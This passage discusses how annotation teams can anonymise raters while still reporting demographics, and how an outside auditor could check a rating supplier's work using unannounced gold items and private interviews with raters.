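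A team can avoid identifying raters by publishing each rater's labels under a random code and reporting personal details only as totals for the whole group. Outsiders then cannot test whether labels differ between groups of raters, so researchers who need to link labels to personal details should get that data under a confidentiality agreement. The team should also tell raters before they start what it will publish. Kunilovskaya and colleagues rightly warn against collecting sensitive information just to satisfy a reporting standard.

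None of this covers the supplier that employs the raters. An outside auditor with access to its records could check how long raters spent on each item, which tasks they skipped and how often reviewers overruled them. The auditor should choose the sample and insert gold items without warning, because a supplier that knew which project was under review could assign its best raters to it. The auditor should also interview raters without managers present, since time records can't show whether someone stopped checking facts to meet a deadline.
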